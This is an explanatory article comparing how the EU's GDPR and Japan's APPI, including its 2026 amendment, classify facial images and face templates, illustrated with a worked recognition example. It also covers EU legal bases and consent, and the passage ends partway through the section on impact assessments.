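# Facial data under the GDPR and Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information: classification, consent and breach notification

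## The two laws, the versions in force and how a face becomes data

Facial recognition software compares pictures of faces to work out whether they show the same person. A phone does this when it unlocks for its owner, and an airport gate does it when it matches a traveller to a passport. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most such uses in the European Union, and the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) does so in Japan. The two laws share many terms, but they classify the same facial data differently and attach different duties to it.

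Both laws are changing. Japan enacted a major amendment in July 2026, most of which does not apply yet, and the EU is still negotiating a proposal known as the Digital Omnibus. An organisation that handles facial data therefore needs to know which of the two laws covers it and which version applies on a given day.

### From a picture to a template

Suppose Aiko arrives at her office, where a camera above the door records video. Each frame that shows her face is a facial image, meaning a photograph or video frame of a face from which nobody has yet taken measurements.

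In the first step, detection, software scans the frame and outputs the coordinates of a rectangle around each face, usually with the positions of the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. At this point the system has located a face but not identified whose it is. A shop that only wants to count its customers can stop here. A recognition system then crops each face and rotates and scales the crop so that the eyes always fall in the same place, because a tilted head would otherwise interfere with the later steps.

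A neural network then turns the crop into a face template (or "embedding"), a list of numbers, often 128 or 512 of them. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. No single number represents the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes. The list is useful only for comparison with other lists from the same network, so one vendor's templates generally don't work in another vendor's product.

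Aiko's employer made a template of her face when she joined and stored it with her staff number. The stored templates are together called the gallery. The system compares the new template with a stored one and produces a score. The score is often the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they point nearly at right angles. If every template has been scaled to length one, the software can calculate this by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The operator chooses a threshold, and any score at or above it counts as a match.

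### Verification and identification

Real templates are far longer than three numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose Aiko's stored template is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the new one from the door camera is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. The gallery also holds the templates of two colleagues, Ben (0, 0.6, 0.8) and Chie (0.8, 0, 0.6), who score 0.36 and 0.64 against the new template. The operator has set the threshold at 0.70.

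Verification compares a face with one stored template. When Aiko taps her staff card, she is in effect claiming to be Aiko, so the system computes only the 0.96 score and opens the door. Identification compares a face with many templates. If Aiko carries no card, the system computes all three scores and returns her name because only hers is above 0.70. Lowering the threshold reduces missed matches but allows more false ones. At 0.60, Chie becomes a second candidate, while at 0.97 the system fails to recognise Aiko.

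In identification, the chance of a false match grows with the size of the gallery. Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, one comparison in 100,000 between two different people gives a false match. A stranger who tries to get in with Aiko's card faces a single comparison, so about one such attempt in 100,000 succeeds. If a shop uses the same algorithm and threshold to compare each visitor with a gallery of 1,000 barred people, the chance of at least one false match per visitor rises to about 1 per cent (1 − 0.99999^1000, if the comparisons are independent, which in practice they are only roughly). With 5,000 visitors a day, none of them barred, the software would wrongly flag around 50 people daily.

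The two uses also leave different data behind. Verification can work with a single template that stays on the person's own card or phone. Identification needs everyone's templates in one searchable place, and the software normally has to compute a template for every face that passes the camera, including those of people who never enrolled and may not know the system exists. One walk through a door can produce a video frame, a crop, a new template, a score and a log entry, and the operator decides how long to keep each. Both laws distinguish the picture from the template, but the legal consequences differ.

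### Purposes, regulators and actors

The GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679, has applied since 25 May 2018. Its first article aims to protect people with regard to the processing of their personal data and to let such data move freely within the Union. The main actor is the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data. A processor acts on the controller's behalf and has its own, shorter list of duties. In the example above, Aiko's employer is the controller, and a cloud company that runs the matching on the employer's instructions is a processor. Each member state has an independent data protection authority, which can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These authorities issue common guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

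The APPI dates from 2003. Its independent regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (個人情報保護委員会, or PPC), supervises both private companies and public bodies. The PPC's annual report to the Diet, Japan's parliament, *令和７年度年次報告* (2026), follows the Act's purpose clause in describing the commission's mission as protecting the rights and interests of individuals while having regard to the usefulness of personal information, including its contribution to new industries and a vigorous economy. The GDPR's second aim concerns the movement of data between member states, but the Japanese clause goes further and treats the use of personal information as a good in itself. This helps explain why the APPI leaves more room for collecting it.

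The main actor under the APPI is the business operator, a private body that handles personal information in a database for its business. Articles 17 to 40 of the Act, *個人情報の保護に関する法律* (2003), set out its duties. Japanese law has no exact counterpart to the processor. A company that entrusts data to a contractor must supervise that contractor. If the contractor is itself a business operator, all the duties in that chapter of the Act also apply to it, as the PPC's secretariat explains in *個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②* (2026), a discussion paper on the rules that will implement the 2026 amendment. The cloud company in Aiko's case would therefore have more duties under the present APPI, at least formally, than it would as a processor under the GDPR. The amendment will change this for some contractors.

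Enforcement in Japan has been light. The PPC cannot yet impose monetary sanctions itself, though the main part of the amendment will give it that power. It can issue recommendations and then orders, but the conditions for an order are strict. Katsuya Uga, a leading scholar of administrative and information law, said in an interview with the legal site BUSINESS LAWYERS, *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), that the commission had hardly ever issued an order. He counted only one emergency order, which needs no prior recommendation, in about twenty years.

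### Reach beyond the border

Both laws can apply to organisations abroad. Article 3 of the GDPR covers two main cases. The first is any controller or processor with an establishment in the Union, if the processing takes place in the context of that establishment's activities, wherever the computers are. The second is organisations with no establishment in the Union that offer goods or services to people there, even free of charge, or monitor people's behaviour there. Nationality and residence are irrelevant, so a Japanese tourist in Lyon has the same protection as a French citizen.

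PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) explains that Article 171 of the APPI applies to a company abroad when it handles information about individuals in Japan as part of supplying goods or services to someone there. This covers a photo app run from California with users in Osaka. Unlike the GDPR, the APPI has no separate ground for monitoring, which matters for facial data. A company outside both jurisdictions might gather photographs of people in Paris and Osaka from the web and sell a face search service only to customers in a third country. An EU authority could argue that the company monitors the people in Paris, but the PPC would first have to find a link with goods or services supplied to someone in Japan.

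The European Commission has found that Japan protects personal data adequately, so companies can send data there without special contracts. Those who receive data from the EU or the United Kingdom on this basis must follow supplementary rules on top of the Act and its guidelines, according to a chart of the Japanese system by the PPC's secretariat, *個人情報等の取扱いに関係する政策の企画立案・実施の考え方について* (2025). If Aiko's employer in Tokyo receives staff photographs from a Paris branch this way, it may have to treat them differently from the photographs it took in Japan.

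### Permission first, or purpose first

The deepest difference between the two laws lies in what an organisation needs before it starts. Under Article 6 of the GDPR, processing is lawful only if at least one of six legal bases applies:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest
- the legitimate interests of the controller or another party, unless the person's own interests outweigh them

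"Processing" covers practically anything one can do with data, including collecting, storing, comparing and deleting it. Every step, from capturing the image to writing the log entry, therefore needs a legal basis. For special category data, the kinds of data listed in Article 9, the controller also needs one of that article's exceptions.

Unlike the GDPR, the APPI permits businesses to use personal information by default, within limits. A business operator must specify the purpose for which it will use the information, notify people of that purpose or make it public, and keep within it. It must not obtain the information by deceit or use it in ways likely to encourage unlawful acts. Within those limits, it does not generally need consent to collect and use personal information, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated*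 (2026). It does need consent to acquire sensitive information, give personal data to a third party, send it abroad, or use it for a purpose other than the stated one, though each of these requirements has statutory exceptions.

Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal bases, and many controllers rely on another. The APPI is easier to satisfy than the GDPR when a company first collects a face, but it can be stricter about disclosure, so a compliance programme built for one law will leave gaps under the other. Suppose a company wants to pass ordinary photographs from its visitor database to a separate firm. Under the GDPR, it might rely on legitimate interests if it can show that they outweigh the visitors' interests. The APPI has no equivalent basis for giving data to third parties, as A&O Shearman points out, so the company needs consent unless one of the Act's exceptions applies.

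### Which version applies, and until when

As of December 2026, organisations in the EU must follow the GDPR without the Omnibus changes. Organisations in Japan must follow the APPI's existing duties, because the only parts of the amendment in force are preparatory provisions that let the government draft the necessary orders.

The Japanese dates below come from the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe's newsletter *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (渡邉 [Watanabe], 2026). The EU starting date and document number come from the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, and the date of the member states' agreement comes from the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

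| Date | Law | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | EU | The Commission tables the Digital Omnibus, COM(2025) 837 |
| February 2026 | EU | The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issue a joint opinion |
| 7 April 2026 | Japan | The cabinet approves the bill and submits it to the Diet |
| 26 May 2026 | Japan | The lower house passes the bill |
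| 10 July 2026 | Japan | The upper house passes it, completing its passage |
| 17 July 2026 | Japan | The government promulgates it as Act No. 56 of 2026 |
| 21 October 2026 | EU | The Council, which represents the member states, agrees its negotiating position, document ST 14756/2026 |
| 17 January 2027 | Japan | A first part takes effect, mainly on penalties |
| February 2027 | EU | Parliament is due to settle its position |
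| By 16 July 2028 | Japan | The main part takes effect |

A&O Shearman gives the last date as 17 July 2028, not 16 July. The commencement clause, as Watanabe reports it, requires the main part to take effect within two years "counted from" the day of promulgation. In Japanese drafting, that phrase means the day of promulgation is the first day of the period, so two years that begin on 17 July 2026 end on 16 July 2028. The earlier date is the one to plan by. It is only an outer limit, because a cabinet order will set the actual day, which may be earlier.

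The Act also leaves many details to cabinet orders and PPC rules. On 1 October 2026 the PPC's secretariat was still proposing its basic approach to these, and the guidelines were to follow later.

The EU timetable is much less certain. The Council took most of a year to reach its position. A draft mandate is dated 21 June (Council of the EU, 2026, *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL*), and in early autumn Germany held up a vote to put forward its own proposal (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The October agreement binds nobody outside the negotiations. Parliament, Council and Commission must next negotiate a common text in the trilogue, which cannot begin until Parliament has its own position (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

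Parliament has not yet agreed on a position. The two members leading the work, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand and the centre-right Aura Salla, were going through more than 1,500 amendments to their first draft in early October. Ströbele Romero describes them as far apart on how much of the GDPR should change. Even if Parliament keeps to its February 2027 timetable, the trilogue and the final votes will still follow, and the date on which any new rule would apply depends on the final text.

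## Deciding whether a file of faces is biometric data

An organisation must classify its facial data before it can work out its duties. The GDPR places a face template among the most protected kinds of data if the controller uses it to identify someone. The APPI currently treats a face template like any other personal information, except that it counts as personal even without a name. Japan's 2026 amendment creates a separate category aimed mainly at face templates, but that part does not apply yet.

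### The European test

The first step is to check whether the file contains personal data, which Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including singling them out. A sharp video frame of Aiko at the office door is personal data even without her name, because her colleagues would recognize her. A frame from a ceiling camera that shows only the crown of a stranger's head probably isn't.

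The second step is to apply the definition of biometric data in Article 4(14). The data must result from "specific technical processing", relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. The article gives "facial images" as an example, but under Recital 51 a photograph counts only when it is processed through specific technical means that allow a person's unique identification or authentication. An ordinary holiday photo therefore does not qualify. Computing the template meets the definition, but detecting and cropping a face does not, because the result is still only a picture.

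The third step is to check the purpose of the processing. The prohibition in Article 9(1) covers biometric data only where the controller processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". The EDPB's Guidelines 3/2019 on video devices, finalised in January 2020, apply this by considering the nature of the data, the means of processing and the purpose. They do not treat raw video footage as biometric data in itself.

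One of the EDPB's examples is a shop that adapts its advertising to the age and gender of the person in front of the screen. If the software only sorts faces into groups, and creates no templates to single anyone out, the EDPB considers the processing outside Article 9, as long as the shop processes no other sensitive data. If the shop stores templates so that a second screen can recognise the same customer and continue the campaign, Article 9 applies from the start. The shop learns nobody's name in either case, so "uniquely identifying" a person includes recognising them again without knowing their name.

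The purpose test also covers passers-by. When a camera checks every face against a short list of wanted people, the EDPB considers that the controller needs an Article 9 exception for everyone it films, including people who match no one on the list.

In principle, a template can be biometric data without being special category data. Suppose Aiko's employer copies its gallery to a test server only to measure how quickly the software loads it. The file still meets the definition in Article 4(14), but the employer can argue that it is not trying to identify anyone. Few controllers could rely on this argument for long, because the original gallery exists to recognise staff, and storing it for that purpose already falls under Article 9.

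The wording leaves it unclear whether Article 9 covers verification. Article 4(14) uses the words "allow or confirm", whereas Article 9(1) mentions only "uniquely identifying". On a narrow reading, Article 9 does not cover checking that Aiko is the rightful holder of her staff card, because the system only confirms a claim and does not search for her identity. The wider reading has better support. Recital 51 mentions authentication alongside identification, and the EDPB treated both as special category processing in its 2023 guidelines on facial recognition in law enforcement, which concern the police but use the same definition. The Digital Omnibus, as the Commission proposed it, would also add an exception for verification where the person alone controls the biometric data or the means of checking them. That exception would be unnecessary if verification were already outside Article 9.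 It is only a proposal, so for now a controller should assume that face verification needs one of the existing exceptions.

### What a plain photograph can reveal

A photograph that is not biometric data can still fall under Article 9. The article also covers data that reveal a person's political opinions, trade union membership, race or ethnic origin, or beliefs about religion or philosophy, as well as data about their health, sex life or sexual orientation. Photographs contain many clues to these things, such as a headscarf, a wheelchair, a union banner or a couple holding hands.

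Two judgments of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, have given such clues more legal weight. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. The state ethics commission published declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. The declarations did not mention anyone's sexual orientation, but a reader could deduce it from the partner's name. The Court held that this was enough for Article 9 to apply.

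Case C-252/21, decided in July 2023, arose from a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority over data about people's visits to other websites and apps. The Court held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. It also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together, without separating them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

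Neither case concerned photographs, so the judgments can be read in two ways. On the broad reading, a portrait of a woman in a headscarf reveals a religious belief, whether or not the controller is interested in it. On the narrower reading, which the EDPB adopted in its video guidelines, footage falls under Article 9 only when the controller processes it to deduce something sensitive, as when a hospital films a patient to monitor their health. Those guidelines predate both judgments and are hard to reconcile with C-252/21, in which the Court treated the controller's aim as irrelevant.

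Almost every portrait gives some hint of ethnic origin, yet under Recital 51 photographs are not systematically special category data. The broad reading must therefore have a limit. The two judgments do not set that limit for pictures, so context is the best available guide. The case for applying Article 9 is much weaker for a folder of passport-style portraits for staff badges than for a folder of photographs of the same people at a union meeting.

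However, the Court's reasoning about deduction does not turn photographs into biometric data. Anyone with the right software could compute a template from Aiko's portrait on the company website, but whether Article 9(1) covers biometric data depends on why the controller is processing them. A portrait used only to show visitors whom they will meet does not qualify.

### Templates stored without names

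Removing the names from a gallery of faces does not necessarily take it outside the GDPR. The leading case is C-413/23 P, *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each name with a code that only the SRB could link to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the commenters about Deloitte.

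The Court held that coded data are not always personal data for every holder. They are personal data for a recipient if it has means that it is reasonably likely to use to identify the people concerned, including by cross-checking with other information. For the SRB, which held the key, the comments remained personal data. Its duty to tell people about recipients therefore depended on its own position when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could identify the commenters. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

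A face template is harder to anonymise than a written comment. Suppose the employer sends its gallery to the software's developer for testing, and Aiko's entry reads "4471: (0.6, 0.8, 0)". The developer has the network that produced those numbers. If it runs a captioned photograph of Aiko from the web through the network and obtains (0.8, 0.6, 0), the similarity score is 0.96, and it knows who number 4471 is. The developer will therefore struggle to show that it has no reasonable means of identifying her. A statistician who receives the same file without access to the network has a better argument, though a promise not to identify anyone will carry less weight than a technical obstacle to doing so.

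If the recipient succeeds with that argument, the file is not personal data for the recipient and so cannot be biometric data either. It remains personal data for the employer, which can identify everyone in it. The Digital Omnibus, as tabled, would add a version of this approach to Article 4(1), so that information would not be personal for a body that cannot identify the person. In their joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS urged the legislators to drop the change. Until the legislators decide, organisations have to work from the Court's judgment.

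### The wider definition in the AI Act

Article 3(34) of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, repeats most of the GDPR's definition of biometric data but omits the requirement that the data allow or confirm unique identification. The AI Act also regulates systems that sort people into groups or infer their emotions, and a definition limited to identification would have excluded many of them.

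Software that detects a smile in a cropped face can therefore use biometric data under the AI Act without doing so under the GDPR. This difference is not entirely clear, because Recital 14 of the AI Act calls for the Act's definition of biometric data to follow the GDPR's. But the recital also lists categorisation and emotion recognition among the uses of biometric data, which supports a wider reading of the Act's definition.

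A company should record its GDPR and AI Act classifications separately. Data can be biometric under the AI Act without falling under Article 9 of the GDPR, and the AI Act may still prohibit some uses of it. Since February 2025, for example, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned using AI to infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

### The Japanese test today

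The Japanese test also begins with whether the information is personal. Article 2(1) of the Act defines personal information as information about a living individual that either identifies a specific person, alone or after easy comparison with other information, or contains an individual identification code. A clear facial image normally meets the first condition. Because the comparison must be easy, that condition is somewhat narrower than the European one, which covers any means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use.

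A template can meet the second condition, and here the reader has to go through three texts. Article 2(2) of the Act covers a string of characters or numbers that someone has converted from part of a person's body for use by a computer, if the string can identify that person and the government has listed its type. The list is in a Cabinet Order, translated as the Ministry of Justice, Japan's *Order for Enforcement of the Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2003). Article 1 of the Order names seven sources:

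- DNA
- the face
- the iris
- the voice
- the gait
- the veins of the hand or fingers
- fingerprints and palm prints

The list describes the face as an appearance that depends on bone structure, skin colour, and the position and shape of the eyes, nose, mouth and other parts. It also includes passport and pension numbers.

Finally, Article 2 of the PPC's Enforcement Rules requires the conversion to use a suitable part of the feature and a suitable method, so that the result is good enough to identify a specific person. The Rules set no numerical threshold for this, such as a maximum rate of false matches.

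The Cabinet Order describes the feature being converted, not the contents of the resulting code. A modern template can therefore qualify even though none of its numbers stands for the nose or the cheekbones. If a network converts Aiko's appearance into 512 numbers that reliably identify her, those numbers are an individual identification code.

The purpose of the software matters in Japan too, though less directly than under Article 9. Watanabe describes facial feature data as information about the eyes, nose, mouth and other features that a device or program intended to identify people has made usable for that purpose. The Japanese test therefore depends mainly on what the tool is for, while Article 9 depends on what the controller is doing with the data.

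When the data includes a code, the result is stricter than in *EDPS v SRB*. Takuya Uehara, a lawyer at Oh-Ebashi, explains in *個人情報保護法の改正と企業実務に与える影響（上）* (2026) that information about a living person containing such a code is always personal information. The developer that received entry 4471 therefore holds personal information in Japan even if it has no photograph of Aiko and no way to get one.

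A company cannot avoid this by deleting the names. The Act has lighter rules for pseudonymised and for anonymised information. Article 2(5) and (6) require the company to remove every individual identification code before it can use either set of rules, so a gallery that keeps its templates qualifies for neither.

### Why Japan does not list templates as sensitive

The nearest Japanese counterpart to special category data is special care-required personal information, and face templates are not on either of the two lists that define it. Article 2(3) of the Act lists race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record and having suffered harm from a crime. Article 2 of the Cabinet Order adds disabilities, the results of medical check-ups, medical guidance or treatment, and criminal or juvenile proceedings against the person.

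The Act's wording appears to exclude templates from this category. The category consists of personal information containing certain "descriptions" (記述等), a term that Article 2(1) defines to exclude individual identification codes. The government therefore apparently could not add templates to the list by Cabinet Order, and the Diet would have to amend the Act itself. As Uehara notes, the present law applies the same rules to personal information whether or not it contains a code.

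English translations can hide the difference. Japan's Ministry of Justice translates the category as "Sensitive Personal Information", which a European reader could easily take to include biometrics.

Photographs can contain special care-required information, but Japan interprets this category more narrowly than the Court of Justice interprets its GDPR equivalent. The PPC's general guidelines exclude information that merely allows someone to guess at a sensitive fact, such as skin colour, which may suggest a person's race but does not establish it. A physical disability that is obvious from a person's appearance does count, but Article 9 of the Cabinet Order lets a business acquire that information without consent by looking at or photographing the person. The exemption covers only the acquisition. The photograph still contains special care-required information, which affects whether the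 business may later pass it on under the opt-out provision.

### The new category in Article 16(5)

The 2026 amendment creates a category called "specified biometric personal information", defined in Article 16(5) of the amended Act, and does not add templates to the list of sensitive information. The definition takes effect with the main part of the amendment, by 16 July 2028. Article 16(5) of the present Act contains an unrelated definition about pseudonymised information, which will move down when the amendment inserts a paragraph.

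In a commentary on the bill, which the Diet passed unchanged, Watanabe and colleagues break the definition into five conditions:

- The information concerns a feature of part of the body.
- A business can obtain it without special technology or great expense.
- The person cannot easily notice that someone is obtaining it.
- Someone has converted it into an individual identification code.
- The personal information in question contains that code.

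The change is aimed mainly at facial features. Uehara lists the concerns behind it: a face stays the same, it makes a person easy to track, and cameras can collect faces automatically, indiscriminately and in large numbers. Collecting fingerprints or iris data usually requires the person's cooperation or special equipment, so these seem likely to remain outside the category. Gait is harder to place, because an ordinary camera can record it without anyone noticing. The PPC used the phrase "facial feature data, etc." (顔特徴データ等) in its reform policy, *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026), and a Cabinet Order will specify which features the category includes.

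That order also matters when people knowingly provide images of their faces. Aiko posed for the photograph her employer used to make her template, so she knew it was being taken. Her template is outside the category if the third condition concerns the particular occasion, but inside it if the condition concerns the type of information, because faces in general are easy to capture without the person noticing.

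The text supports the second reading. The Cabinet Order is to list kinds of information, not occasions. Article 35(7) also limits people's right to stop the use of these data if they agreed beforehand to the collection or creation of the template. Those people must have known about the template, so the limit would have little purpose if knowledge alone took a template out of the category. Uehara also expects employers with face-recognition doors to notify their staff and obtain consent under the new rules, which assumes that the rules cover enrolled staff.

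Specified biometric personal information is not classed as special care-required information. The amendment adds rules on notice, requests to stop and the opt-out provision. Watanabe stresses that it does not ban the collection of these data or make consent a general condition for collecting them. The ordinary rules still apply to plain face photographs and to images that a company does not use to identify people.

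### Templates that arrive from the EU

If the Paris branch sends its face templates to Tokyo under the 2019 adequacy decision, they do not keep their European status under Japanese law. The supplementary rules annexed to that decision add only data about sex life, sexual orientation and trade union membership to the Japanese list of sensitive data, not biometric data. A Japanese recipient must treat these three kinds of data as special care-required information when they come from the EU, although the APPI does not normally require this.

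The templates therefore arrive as personal information containing individual identification codes, like those the Tokyo office made itself, and will fall into the Article 16(5) category on the same terms once it applies. Photographs may be affected more. A picture showing a French employee as a member of a union delegation could count as special care-required information in Tokyo, while the same picture of a Japanese colleague would not.

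The GDPR still applies when the Paris branch sends the templates, because sending them is itself processing and needs an Article 9 exception. If the Tokyo company falls within the GDPR's territorial scope in its own right, it must also continue to treat the templates as special category data. The supplementary rules also limit the recipient to the purpose for which the European sender supplied the data, so the Tokyo office could not use templates it received for door entry to monitor attendance.

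### Six files under both tests

The table applies both tests to six common files. "Contested" means the law supports more than one reading. The last column describes rules that Japan has enacted but that do not apply yet. For that column, we assume the Cabinet Order will include faces.

| File | GDPR now | APPI now | APPI under the new Article 16(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff photographs | Personal data, not biometric. Contested: special category if a picture shows, for example, religious dress | Personal information without a code; special care-required if a disability is obvious | Outside the category |
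| Door-entry template gallery | Biometric; special category if the door searches all staff. Contested: verification against one template | Personal information with codes; not special care-required | Contested: probably inside, even though staff enrolled knowingly |
| Anonymous footfall counts | Totals are not personal data. Contested: brief templates that prevent double counting | Totals are not personal information. Contested: the same brief templates | Outside if the system does not identify people. Contested: the same brief templates |
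| Age or emotion estimates | Personal data if linked to a person; not biometric without a template. Contested: health data | Personal information if linked to a person; no code. Contested: medical history | Outside unless the file also holds templates |
| Shoplifter watchlist with templates | Biometric and special category. Contested: also criminal offence data | Personal information with codes; special care-required if it records a conviction or arrest | Inside |
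| Scraped training set | Personal data. Contested: special category through visible traits or through templates made in training | Personal information where people are identifiable. Contested: templates made in training | Contested: depends on the same templates |

The dispute matters little for the staff photographs while the company uses them only for badges and the internal directory. If a manager searches the folder for people in headscarves, Article 9 applies under both European readings, because the company is then using the pictures to find out employees' religion.

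Whether the door-entry gallery is special category data depends on how the door works. If the camera searches the whole gallery whenever someone approaches, the gallery is special category data under any reading of "uniquely identifying". If staff tap a card before the camera checks their face, the check falls outside Article 9 only under the narrow reading, which the EDPB rejects.

Footfall counting raises no difficulty if the software only detects heads. The video frames are personal data even if they exist for less than a second, but the Saturday total of 5,000 visitors isn't. Problems begin when the shop wants to count each visitor only once. To avoid counting Ben again after he steps outside for a phone call, the software has to compare his face with earlier ones. The shop can argue that its templates only distinguish one visitor from another, because it deletes them after ten minutes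 and links them only to a counter. But under the EDPB's approach, detecting that someone has come back is unique identification, however briefly the template is stored. The EDPB's example of the two advertising screens is so similar to this case that the shop should plan for Article 9 to apply.

The shop has a somewhat better case in Japan. Watanabe reports that, as the government explains it, measuring crowds without aiming to identify individuals is outside the new category. The opposing argument is that numbers that let the shop recognise Ben ten minutes later may meet the standard in the Enforcement Rules, whatever the shop's purpose.

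Age estimates are usually straightforward, but emotion estimates can become health data. An employer could plausibly say that a single label such as "tired" or "sad" records a passing expression and not a medical condition. But a system that flags Aiko as probably depressed after a month of such labels produces information about her health, and under C-252/21 it does not matter if the system is wrong. The Japanese answer is less certain. The Cabinet Order covers the results of examinations by doctors and other medical staff, and this flag is not one. The PPC's exclusion of mere clues also suggests that the flag is not covered. However, once the word "depression" is in Aiko's file, the file contains a statement about an illness and not just a clue to one.

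The shoplifter watchlist contains biometric data for identification, so Article 9 of the GDPR applies. Article 10 may also apply. It allows the processing of data relating to criminal convictions and offences only where an official authority controls it or a law authorises it. Article 10 could be read as covering only offences that a court or authority has dealt with, which would exclude a guard's suspicion. It could also be read as covering a list headed "shoplifters" because the list relates to offences, whether or not anyone was charged. National laws and authorities can settle this differently, so a chain with shops in several member states has to check the position in each state.

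The Japanese rules distinguish more sharply between official action and an accusation. Special care-required information includes a criminal record, which means a final conviction, and the Cabinet Order adds the fact that the authorities arrested, searched or prosecuted someone as a suspect. An entry that reads "arrested on 3 May" is therefore special care-required information, while "put a bottle in her bag on 3 May" is not, even if the video supports the second entry better.

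A scraped training set starts out as photographs, often with captions or account names. Under the GDPR, the argument about visible traits is much stronger at this scale, because some of the millions of pictures will show religious practice, illness or political activity. C-252/21 suggests that one sensitive item can affect how the whole set is classified if the developer collected the items together without separating them.

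Whether training a recognition network on the set also makes it biometric data is a separate dispute. The developer can argue that it computes templates to adjust the network and does not want to know who anyone is, so it lacks the purpose in Article 9(1), uniquely identifying a person. The opposing argument is that training groups the pictures by person and pushes each person's templates closer together, which requires the developer to treat every face as belonging to one particular individual. The EDPB does not require a name for unique identification.

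In Japan, the dispute is over whether a template that exists in memory for a fraction of a second makes the set information "containing" an individual identification code. The Act sets no minimum period, so a cautious developer would assume that even a template this brief does. A developer that discards each template at once can still argue that the set never contained a code, but one that keeps the templates, for example to find duplicate pictures of the same person, cannot.

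## Finding a legal basis and obtaining consent for face recognition in the EU

A controller whose face templates fall under Article 9 needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9(2) before it processes them. The Court of Justice confirmed this in December 2023 in case C-667/21. A German medical service had assessed, for a health insurer, whether one of the service's own employees was fit for work, and he sued over the use of his health data. The Court held that a controller using the Article 9 exception for such assessments must also satisfy one of the six legal bases in Article 6.

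Shops commonly run ordinary security cameras on the basis of legitimate interests, but Article 9(2) has no exception for legitimate interests. A shop that adds facial template matching to the same cameras therefore has to find another ground, and often there isn't one.

These rules apply now. The Digital Omnibus would add an exception for some kinds of verification, but it is still only a proposal.

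### The order of decisions

An organisation that wants to deploy face recognition can take the questions in this order:

1. What is the purpose, and would something less intrusive achieve it?
2. Which Article 6 basis covers the processing?
3. Which Article 9(2) exception covers every person whose template the system will compute?
4. What does the impact assessment show?
5. What will the controller tell people, and when?

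Necessity comes first because failing this test can end the project. In C-708/18, a 2019 case about cameras in the common parts of a Romanian apartment building, the Court asked whether the owners could reasonably achieve their aim just as effectively with less interference in people's rights. If the Paris branch of Aiko's employer wanted a face-recognition door like the one in Tokyo, it would have to explain why a staff card with a PIN is not enough. A laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens may have a good reason, but an ordinary office probably doesn't.

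The duty in Article 5 of the GDPR to process no more data than necessary applies whatever the legal basis, including consent. In 2025 the Spanish authority, the AEPD, fined the football club Osasuna €200,000 over face recognition at its stadium gates, although fans could choose whether to use it. The authority considered the processing unnecessary because tickets and membership cards already served the same purpose.

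A private employer or shop will usually consider consent or legitimate interests as its Article 6 basis. Contract is seldom a valid basis because the processing has to be objectively indispensable to what the customer is buying, and a gym, for example, can provide its machines without scanning anyone's face. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks and normally need a law that gives them the task.

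Article 9(2) leaves fewer choices. Explicit consent is the exception that private companies use most. The employment law exception applies only where EU or national law, or a collective agreement under national law, authorises the processing. The exception for substantial public interest also needs a basis in EU or national law. The exception for legal claims covers only processing necessary to bring or defend a claim, not general efforts to catch thieves. Another exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", but under the EDPB's video guidelines, walking in front of a camera does not make a person's biometric data public.

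The legal basis can also depend on national law, because Article 9(4) lets member states add conditions for biometric data. In France, a binding regulation issued in 2019 by the data protection authority, the CNIL, allows employers to use biometrics where strictly necessary to control access to workplaces and equipment. The employer has to document why other methods are inadequate and should normally let the employee keep the template, for example on a card. The Paris branch might therefore be able to use a biometric door lawfully without asking its staff for consent, though probably not with the central gallery that Tokyo uses.

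Article 22 also restricts decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly serious effects. If such a decision relies on special category data, the controller needs explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest. A system falls outside Article 22 if a guard examines each alert before acting, but not if the guard ejects everyone it flags.

### Impact assessment and notice

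Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. It lists two situations that cover most public face recognition: large-scale use of special category data and large-scale systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area. Smaller systems often need an assessment too. Guidelines endorsed by the EDPB list nine criteria for high risk, and processing that meets two of them normally requires an assessment. Face recognition at an office door meets at least two, because it uses sensitive data and the people it scans are in a weak position relative to the controller.

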